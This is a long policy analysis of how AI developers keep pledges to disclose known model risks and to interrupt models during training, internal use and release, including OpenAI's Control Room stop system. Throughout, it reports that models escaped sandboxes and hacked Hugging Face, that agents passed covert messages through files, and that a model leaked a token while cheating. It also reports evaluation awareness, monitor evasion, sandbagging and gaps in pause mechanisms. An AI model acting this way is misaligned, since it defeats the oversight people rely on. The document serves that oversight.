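Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its products and rents out computers that run many other companies' models. Its framework covers another developer's model only if Microsoft has fine-tuned it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The framework therefore doesn't cover models that Microsoft only hosts.

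The interruption pledge probably applies more broadly. If Microsoft sells access to another company's model from its own data centres, it can cut that access off, so the operation is within its control in the ordinary sense. Microsoft could object that the Call assigns responsibility to each actor "based on their role", and that it acts here as a host, not a developer. The objection has some merit for disclosure, because the original developer usually knows far more about a model's risks. It is weaker for interruption, which depends on who is able to stop the model.

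Microsoft's control is less clear when a customer rents its machines and runs downloaded weights on them. Microsoft can turn off the machines, but it may not know which model is running, and looking inside could violate the customer's privacy. Expecting an instant response would be unreasonable, but one could still ask whether Microsoft has a procedure for finding and stopping a dangerous model once somebody reports it.

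### Cohere

Cohere (2025) released version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and wrote the framework with them in mind. In its announcement, Cohere (2025) stressed "real-world risks" and the need to protect intellectual property, customer data and employee information.

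This emphasis is very different from Anthropic's concern with threats to civilisation. It suits part of the disclosure pledge fairly well, because a model that leaks customers' data poses a known risk even if it doesn't threaten lives. But the pledge also covers risks that fall mostly on other people, such as a model's usefulness to hackers, and a business customer's worries are a poor guide to those. Cohere wrote that it would update the framework, so anyone relying on it may need a newer version.

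A company's ability to interrupt a model depends largely on where the model runs. Cohere can stop the models on its own service. It also offers to install models on customers' own systems, where it may be unable to intervene unless the contract and the software allow it. A bank that pays for a private installation to keep outsiders away from its data would probably not want Cohere to be able to shut the model down remotely.

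### Which signatories are developers of frontier models

Both pledges appear under the heading "Developers of frontier models", and the better reading is that this heading governs both. One could argue that the pledge on shutdown mechanisms covers every AI developer that signed, because its sentence starts with just "Developers". But the drafters also used the broader word elsewhere, for example in the commitment to a common evaluation framework, which suggests that they chose the narrower heading deliberately.

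Since the Call doesn't define a frontier model, a company's own description of its products is good evidence of whether the pledges cover it. Mistral's documentation calls Medium 3 "frontier-class", and Microsoft and Cohere put the word "frontier" in the titles of their frameworks. Any of them would find it awkward to claim that the pledges don't apply to it, even if its models are not the best. Mistral's Large 4 isn't the best, at least in coding. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4's in 78% of cases.

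The case is much weaker for the smaller companies. An image model from Black Forest Labs or a video model from Synthesia could be the best of its kind without being near the highest level of general capability. These models have serious known risks, such as fake intimate pictures and impersonation. It would be good if both companies disclosed those risks, but the pledge probably doesn't oblige them to.

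Hugging Face publishes some models of its own, but it matters here mainly as a host. It distributes the weights of Large 4 and can remove them from its site, which would stop new downloads from there. Removing weights could slow the spread of a dangerous model, but the pledge most likely does not cover it, because Hugging Face would be acting as a platform rather than as a frontier developer.

It is less clear whether Domyn is a frontier developer. It builds language models for banks and other regulated businesses, and it signed the EU's Code of Practice. But the Code is for providers of general-purpose models, a much wider group than frontier developers, so the signature is weak evidence. Independent tests comparing Domyn's best model with the leading ones would help.

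Sakana AI, whose signature is unconfirmed, is also hard to classify. The company is best known for systems that automate scientific research, some of which rely on other developers' models. If a company combines several frontier models into a more capable system, it is unclear whether it has developed a frontier model. The Paris Call doesn't seem to address this question.

These five companies may have safety policies even though they are not on METR's list. The list covers only policies for frontier models, and a company that makes videos would have little reason to write one. All the signatory companies share the Call's general commitments, including compliance with recognised safety standards, whether or not they develop frontier models.

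| Company | Do the two pledges reach it? | Disclosure | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Yes | Test results and a refusal rate for Large 4; no public framework found | Must cover training and hosted models; cannot cover downloaded weights |
| Microsoft | Yes | Promises to publish capabilities, limitations and risk ratings, except sensitive information | Promises to pause if it cannot reduce a risk, but not to maintain a mechanism; probably must cover models it hosts |
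| Cohere | Yes, by its own description | Framework from February 2025, with an emphasis on business security | Must cover its own service; customers' installations depend on the contract and software |
| Domyn | Doubtful | Due only if its models count as frontier models | Same condition |
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably no duty under the pledge | Probably no duty, though it can remove weights from its site |
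| Black Forest Labs | Probably not | Probably no duty under the pledge | Probably no duty |
| Synthesia | Probably not | Probably no duty under the pledge | Probably no duty |
| Sakana AI | Signature unconfirmed | Unclear | Unclear |

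## Checking whether known risks have been disclosed

To check whether a signatory keeps the disclosure pledge, an outsider has to compare the risks that the company had evidence of with the risks that it told people about. The length of its documents is a poor guide. In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report when it declined to pause its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Even a report that long could leave out the finding that matters most. It helps to work in this order:

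1. List the risks for which the company had evidence, and the date on which it got each piece of evidence.
2. Find what the company published about each risk, and when it first did so.
3. Compare the two lists for substance, timing and omissions.
4. Decide whether each gap is a justified redaction or silence.

Listing the evidence takes most of the work, because outsiders never see everything a company knows.

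### What the company had evidence of

A company's own tests usually supply most of the evidence, and outsiders see only the results the company releases. Outsiders can also check older system cards. For example, if a company reported in September that its model could hide its reasoning, it can't plausibly claim in November that it had no reason to look for the same problem in the next version.

Outside tests are easier to trace, because evaluators often publish their own results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, keeps a public list of its assessments with their dates and main findings. Companies sometimes name their testers too. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. OpenAI had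 given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidate. A checker can ask each of these bodies whether the system card left out anything important. OpenAI wrote that it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant", so it evidently does not promise to report all of them.

Victims or regulators often reveal incidents, but staff warnings are the hardest evidence to get. Until governments set up the confidential channels they promised in the Call, outsiders mostly depend on resignations, leaks and casual remarks. In August, Altman told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The remark is vague, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to deny having evidence of misalignment. Outsiders could reasonably ask which models he meant and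 whether the company has since released any of them.

A finding should go on the list from the day somebody at the company had the evidence, even if senior managers took weeks to accept it. Otherwise a company could postpone a meeting to delay the date from which it counts as knowing about a risk. Doubtful findings should also be listed, and marked as doubtful, since a later incident may confirm them.

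### What the company published, and when

System cards can change after release, so it helps to save a copy on the first day. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it corrected mislabelled charts and a small error in the description of one result, and listed the changes at the front of the card.

OpenAI made a more important change in September. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 9 September, six days after publication, the company clarified how Astra's training related to what appears to be the same test.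 It also expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The launch page had given the 0% result without this warning. A timeline would therefore credit OpenAI with the fuller account from 9 September, not from the launch on 3 September.

Launch pages are generally a poor place to look for risks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on safety and alignment, but it comes after sections on professional documents, web design and code style. Few customers will read the system card, but a risk that appears only there still counts as disclosed, since anyone can read it.

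### Comparing the two lists

When comparing the substance of disclosures, it helps to ask what kind of claim each test result supports. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes tests of whether a model can do something, tests of whether its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. It recommends that a report specify the claim and give evidence that the result is valid. This advice is also useful for reading OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader cannot tell from this comparison how many times Astra misbehaved.

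The simplest measure of timing is the number of days between the evidence of a risk and its first publication. It also matters whether the risk was published before the model's release. By that standard, OpenAI did well with Astra's hacking abilities. It warned about them in August, 16 days before the release, when it could easily have waited for the system card.

Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page marks them. One way to find them is to compare the tables of contents of two successive cards for sections that have disappeared. Another is to search the card for each item on the list of evidence. If an outside tester reported a problem and the card has only a general sentence about "areas for improvement", the company has probably left the problem out.

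A company can withhold details without breaching the pledge if it marks the redaction, gives a good reason, and still lets readers see that the risk exists and how serious it is. If it leaves the risk out without saying so, readers don't know that there is anything to ask about. In doubtful cases, one can ask whether the company could have stated the conclusion without the sensitive detail, which is usually possible.

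Late disclosure is a related problem. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers have long given software makers this time, which makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit immediately. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that a model misleads users about its work, because publishing it helps users and gives attackers very little.

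### OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, eight days after the signing. It covers the new version of Astra and the cheaper Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major system cards, goes through its opening summary point by point. Apart from the models' dangerous abilities, the unfavourable findings that Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes from the summary are these:

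- Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- Both had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.
- Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised when somebody was testing it.
- In some tests, Astra was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

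OpenAI also rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes OpenAI harshly, gives it credit for admitting this.

OpenAI has done fairly well on substance. An informed outsider can tell from the summary what could go wrong. However, the summary gives only the direction of each change, and a reader has to search the detailed sections for its size.

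The finding on evaluation awareness makes all the favourable results less reliable, so it deserves more attention than its place in the list suggests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. In October, Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but its outputs also mentioned being tested much more often, so Apollo had less confidence in the improvement. The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

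The finding about monitors also looks worse alongside the September documents, in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI has now reported a decline in two successive releases, which a reader of the November card alone might miss. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI does not seem to have a plan to fix the problem, though the pledge only requires it to disclose the risk.

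A system card for one release leaves out models still inside the company, so readers cannot tell from it what Altman meant in August. OpenAI has no other regular publication that would clarify this. If the disclosure pledge covers unreleased models, the lack of regular reporting on them is the largest gap in OpenAI's record.

### Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic launched its new models on 9 November, the day it signed the Call. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Companies usually disclose impressive capabilities without a pledge, and the page describes many, including producing a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

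The system card describes a biology trial in which teams worked on two research scenarios with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results at length. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

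This disclosure comes close to meeting the pledge. Anthropic gives the capability, the limitation and enough numbers for an outsider to disagree, but withholds the biological details. It concluded that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, the one for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed its conclusion. The criticism is fair, because without such a number readers can follow the trend from card to card but can't tell how close a model is to the threshold.

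Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as "low". It raised the rating from "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, dated 1 September, after disclosures about incidents.

The sharpest dispute is about automated AI research. A few days before the launch, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is two years of AI progress in one year. METR's central estimate is just below that and its upper estimate is well above it, although faster research inside one company is not quite the same as faster progress. Anthropic decided that its model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks it clearly should have decided that the model had. If this is the part of its policy that Anthropic activated in November, the company may have changed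 its mind after publishing the card.

A company can disclose a risk even if it misjudges it, so whether METR or Anthropic is right doesn't matter much for the disclosure pledge. METR's estimate was public before the launch, so anyone could compare it with Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic also discusses risks outside the card. Its August risk report, the company's most recent long assessment at the time of the launch, treats known and unknown misalignment separately. One section covers ways the report's argument could fail, for instance if models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes or notice tests more often. Anthropic candidly rates catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". But the report is older than the 5.2 models. Under Anthropic's timetable, the next one should appear between November and February, and it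 will be the first that readers can check against the pledge.

According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of these is a capability, limitation or risk in itself, so withholding them is compatible with the pledge.

### Mistral Large 4

The pledge's wording does not limit it to models released after signing, though Mistral might argue for that limit because it released the weights of Large 4 before it signed the Call. People who run downloaded copies need evidence of danger at least as much now as they did in October.

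Mistral has published the model's hacking scores and refusal rate. Nothing it has published clearly matches two other items on the list of evidence, which are whatever the outside testers found during the preview and how the model behaves once somebody has removed its refusals. If Mistral has tested the model with its refusals removed, the result is a known risk and should be public, but Mistral has broken no promise if it hasn't run that test.

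Mistral could easily fill both gaps with a page or two, without having to publish instructions for an attack.

### The Hugging Face incident as a timed example

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident predates the Call, so it cannot be a breach of the pledge. It is still a useful exercise in judging the timing of a disclosure, because several different time periods were running at once.

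According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the trouble began about two months earlier, when models in training gained internet access they were not supposed to have. The group also writes that a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments communicating. So OpenAI's staff had at least some evidence of a control problem before the company disclosed the break-in. On 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (listed with that date on its *Security* page).

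| Date in 2026 | Event | Clock that starts or stops |
|---|---|---|
| About late May | Models in training gain unauthorised internet access | Earliest possible evidence of the underlying risk |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | First public disclosure |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a longer account | Fuller disclosure |
| 3 September | OpenAI reports a test inspired by the incident | Evidence on whether newer models behave the same way |

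A fair judgment of whether OpenAI kept a known risk secret depends on the day it detected the break-in and the day it told Hugging Face. The two-month gap does not prove that OpenAI kept the risk secret for that long. It is best to start by asking both companies for the two dates, since each has reasons to give a different answer.

The notice to Hugging Face should have come fastest, within hours if possible, because the company needed to protect itself and could keep the information confidential. The public could reasonably wait until the companies had fixed the vulnerability. The legal deadlines for reporting to authorities are a rough guide to how long disclosure should take. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident. Counting back from 21 July, those limits give 16 July and 6 July. These rules may not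 have applied to this case, and they don't set deadlines for telling the public. Still, it would be hard to call OpenAI slow if it detected the break-in after 16 July, or prompt if it knew in June.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about a month into the trouble in training, so a checker should look at what OpenAI wrote about control problems in its documents for that model. OpenAI should have told readers in June that its models sometimes got out of their test environments, but only if staff already understood what the agents were doing.

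A second case from the same summer has clearer dates. On 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute began a routine test of hacking skills on networks built to imitate real ones. Nine days later, on 3 August, it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. For the disclosure pledge, any delay by OpenAI is measured from 3 August, because until then the institute had the evidence and the company did not. OpenAI responded by calling for clearer procedures for notifying and escalating incidents, which would also make such timelines easier to establish.

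### What the transparency indices measure

Two indices offer a quick way to compare companies, though neither measures exactly what the pledge requires.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 points of information about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35 and Mistral 18, down from Mistral's 55 the year before. The 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible. The other six signatory companies were not in the 2025 edition.

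Many of the points concern matters such as training data and computing power, so earning or losing them doesn't show whether a company has disclosed the dangers it knows of. The index also records whether a company gave information, not whether that information was complete.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more relevant. A panel of experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In July 2025, Anthropic received a C+ overall and OpenAI a C. In December 2025, both received a C+, and no company did better. Neither edition graded Mistral. The overall grade also covers things other than disclosure, such as a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI, so the separate grades for risk assessment and information sharing are more useful here. The grades also depend on the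 judgement of a small panel, chosen by an organisation that wants much stricter controls on AI.

Individual cases of late or missing system cards can be more informative than a score. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025 but didn't publish the system card until 25 February, 23 days later. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a card, arguing that the model was not a frontier model. It could make the same argument under the Call. Its record has since improved, and the card for GPT-6 Astra has the same date as the release.

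### How independent evaluators test a developer's account

Indices and timelines rely on what companies publish. Independent evaluators can sometimes check those publications against what happened inside the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the evaluators' role as confirming or adding to the evidence for safety claims and protecting against blind spots.

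Until recently, evaluators mostly tested models from outside. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. This access helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but it is much less useful for finding out what the company already knew.

The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November go further, since evaluators will work inside the company. Their tasks and access differ considerably:

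| Evaluator | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | Its researchers analyse the model's internal workings with their own software |
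| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in ways that its tests missed? | Versions of the model from the run, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and selected tests and safety documents |

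Transluce and Apollo Research have the assignments most relevant to the disclosure pledge. Transluce will see internal test results and can compare them with what OpenAI has told the public. Apollo Research will examine whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, which outsiders could otherwise learn only from OpenAI or a whistleblower. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some.

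Apollo Research plans two public reports, under terms that both protect and restrict what it can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

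Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce controls what goes into its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds a serious danger in such a model, the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. The two organizations agreed to this restriction in advance, and it covers the case where the wording of the disclosure pledge is least clear. OpenAI would be wise to publish such a finding itself, since it could no longer claim not to know about the danger.

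Anthropic has also let outsiders examine its work. METR assessed the abilities of Mythos 5.2 for the system card, and it also assessed the acceleration of research inside the company. The second assessment has already been awkward for Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. The August risk report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent.

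Government institutes have some advantages over private evaluators, since they don't depend on the industry for income and can handle secrets that a company would not show a nonprofit. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and OpenAI gave each test a section in the system card. The institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of its GPT-6.2 Astra results "Misaligned!", so OpenAI evidently did not keep unwelcome findings out of the card. But the public often reads the institute's findings in a document the developer wrote, and a short section may omit things the institute would have stressed.

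### The objection that developers choose their evaluators

Critics object that an evaluator the developer has chosen is not really independent. OpenAI picked the four organisations, decides what they may see, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. A developer can also choose not to invite back an evaluator who was troublesome last time. Evaluators know this and may soften their reports without being asked.

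Developers appear to have some control over what evaluators publish. METR did its June evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers decided which non-public information METR could reveal. Lawyers normally check for secrets, but it is less clear why a communications team needs to approve a safety evaluation.

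Financial conflicts of interest are another worry. Mowshowitz relates that The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Turning down the offer suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates still has a conflict of interest.

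The evaluators and OpenAI have several replies. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and equipment. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how this affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard. OpenAI's own rules cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish findings unwelcome to that company.

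These replies are a better answer to the charge that companies can buy evaluators' conclusions than to the charge that companies can narrow evaluators' questions. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

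OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but insists that it does not keep Altman's promise. That seems about right, since it's reasonable for a first attempt to be narrow, but Altman could have made a narrower promise.

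A report that a company hid a risk is strong evidence when it comes from an evaluator the company chose, because everyone involved had reasons to avoid that conclusion. If the same evaluator reports no problem, the evidence is weaker, because the finding covers only what the evaluator could see. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and readers of its report may want to look first at the list of requests that OpenAI turned down.

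## How a model can be interrupted in training, internal use and release

An outsider can check much of the disclosure pledge by reading what companies disclose. The interruption pledge is harder to check that way because it concerns the systems for interrupting a model, which have to do different jobs as the model moves from training to release. During training, the model practises tasks on the company's own computers. Later, the company's staff use it, and it often has access to their files and accounts. After release, it may answer millions of customers from several companies' data centres.

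A developer can restrict, pause or shut down the model at any of these stages. A restricted model keeps running, but with fewer users, tools or permissions. A pause stops the model but keeps everything needed to resume. A shutdown ends the work, and anyone who wants the model back has to start again.

| Stage | Restriction | Pause | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model loses tools or network access. Tasks that need them stall until engineers restore a safe version. | The company loses the work since the last save and can resume from there. | The company loses the run and starts again, from the beginning or from an older saved copy. |
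| Internal use | Staff approve risky actions themselves, which slows them down. They can lift the restriction at any time. | Agents stop in the middle of tasks. They can resume once somebody has checked their changes. | Staff fall back on an older model or work by hand. A later restart needs new credentials and a clean workspace. |
| After release | Some customers lose access, or everyone loses one feature. Either can return quickly. | All customers lose the service for a while. The company can restore it in minutes, though some customers may have left. | Customers have to rebuild and retest their products on another model. |

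Companies do not all mean the same thing by a pause. *Control Channel*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the commands for controlling the institute's testing software, Inspect. An operator can cancel a running test or "drain" it, which lets attempts already under way finish but starts no new ones. The ordinary pause command also only prevents new work, unless the operator adds an option that holds the attempts in progress. Draining is sensible for keeping the results tidy, but if an agent is halfway through breaking into something, both draining and the ordinary pause let it finish. When a company claims that it can pause its models, it is worth asking what happens to work already in progress.

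### Stopping a training run

In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. It takes no actions, so engineers only have to halt the computation. Reinforcement learning is harder to stop because the model writes code, runs programs and sometimes searches for information, while the training software scores its attempts and adjusts its weights. Engineers then have to stop three things:

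1. the model's output, because every new action starts there
2. the practice environments, meaning the isolated computers on which the model runs programs, because a program can keep going after the model has gone quiet
3. the updates to the weights, or the model will go on learning from attempts it made before the stop

It is better to freeze the practice environments than to delete them, since they contain the evidence of what went wrong.

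A restriction at this stage usually means removing a model's tools. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored "a more limited and secure path for code execution", then checked each workload before letting it resume. Such a restriction can amount to a pause for some runs, because a model can't practise programming without running programs.

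Pauses are fairly cheap because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, and saves a checkpoint every half hour. A sudden stop then wastes at most 5,000 chip-hours, or $15,000. Leaving the chips idle afterwards costs $30,000 an hour, or about $10 million over two weeks. But the company can usually use the chips for other work. During OpenAI's two-week pause in August, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For a company in a race, the delay probably matters more than the money.

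Resuming from a checkpoint can be a bad idea because the checkpoint preserves a model's unwanted behavior along with its skills. In September, after a research model got around its network restrictions, OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training and planned a fresh run with better alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes less retraining than starting over, but engineers may not know roughly when the behavior began, which they need to know to choose the checkpoint.

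### Stopping agents that staff use

When OpenAI employees start using a model for real work, it leaves the isolated research environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this in its 18 November document on managing frontier risk and calls it a major change in risk, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Interruption also becomes more complicated, because cutting off the model's output is only the first step.

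Imagine that an engineer has asked an agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent starts doing something alarming. Somebody has to:

1. block the agent's requests to the model, and those of any other agents it has started
2. revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens it uses
3. end the programs it has started, including any that it scheduled for later or placed on rented machines
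4. look for what it left behind, such as files, messages and changes to code

People could easily forget to cancel credentials when they switch off a model. TechSpot reports that, in an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, an internal model publicly posted a researcher's GitHub token while looking for a way to cheat at proving a theorem. GitHub is a site where programmers store code, and a token works much like a password. Switching off the model would not have protected the researcher, because anyone who had copied the token could use it until somebody cancelled it.

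The July incident shows why the last step is necessary. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages, according to 日本時事新聞. If engineers stop one agent but leave its notes in place, the next agent can read them and continue the work.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. If it has moved half the records from one database to another, stopping it may leave both unusable. Engineers can reduce this risk by having agents work on copies, or in small steps that are easy to reverse. Otherwise, whoever can stop the agent has to weigh a broken database against what the agent might do next, and will probably hesitate.

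A milder option is to require the agent to request approval before acting. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that flags potentially dangerous actions and refers them to the user. This adds little work for users when requests are rare, but if they come every few minutes, people tend to approve them without reading.

### Withdrawing a released model

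After release, the most common interruption affects a single user. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons work or the illicit copying of its models, and it can combine evidence from several accounts. It can reserve the strongest abilities for people it has vetted, as in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders. A developer can also disable one feature for everyone. A chatbot that can no longer browse the web or run code can still answer most questions.

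A developer can interrupt the whole service by no longer accepting requests or by sending them to an older model. Using an older model disrupts customers less, provided that it doesn't have the same fault, which two versions trained in similar ways might well share.

Interrupting a model takes longer when partners host copies of it. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes between developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers (which offer them to end users) and users. It proposes that governments require each of them to secure the systems it controls. This seems a reasonable way to divide responsibility for security, but in an emergency the developer has to reach every provider. If the developer stops its own service within a minute but one cloud partner takes an hour to find the right engineer, the model keeps running for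 that hour.

A developer could have its partners' servers request permission at regular intervals to keep running the model, and stop if the developer refuses. This is fast, but some partners will not accept another company being able to shut down a model remotely in their data centres. The developer could instead sign a contract with each partner that includes an emergency phone number and a deadline. That is slower and depends on people answering the phone, but it may be all that a smaller developer can negotiate. The Call covers operations within a developer's control, so either arrangement is relevant to whether a signatory has kept its pledge.

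### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has published an unusually specific account of how it stops models during research. It announced its system, Control Room, on 9 November 2026, the day it signed the Call. The system connects "every research inference workload", according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Inference means running a model to produce output, so these workloads include the attempts a model makes in training, tests of the model, and data processing.

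A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether it still has permission, and refuses.

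The job can continue to produce output for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, which lets a job briefly continue on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

The inference engine is a sensible place to put the switch, because a stop then doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function into their own program. Researchers write a lot of hasty code, and a safety measure that relied on all of them would eventually fail.

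The inference engine also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, until Control Room is working again. This fail-safe design goes further than the Call clearly requires. But one fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. After a few false stops, engineers would want a way around the system, for instance to rescue an expensive run. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI has built one, and who can use it.

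The 35-second figure applies only to research jobs. The default stop covers all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to the rest of its research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its public services have a more centralised design and their own means of taking a model offline. It is less clear which switch applies when employees use an unreleased model in their own version of ChatGPT. The Call expressly mentions internal use, so OpenAI ought to be able to explain this.

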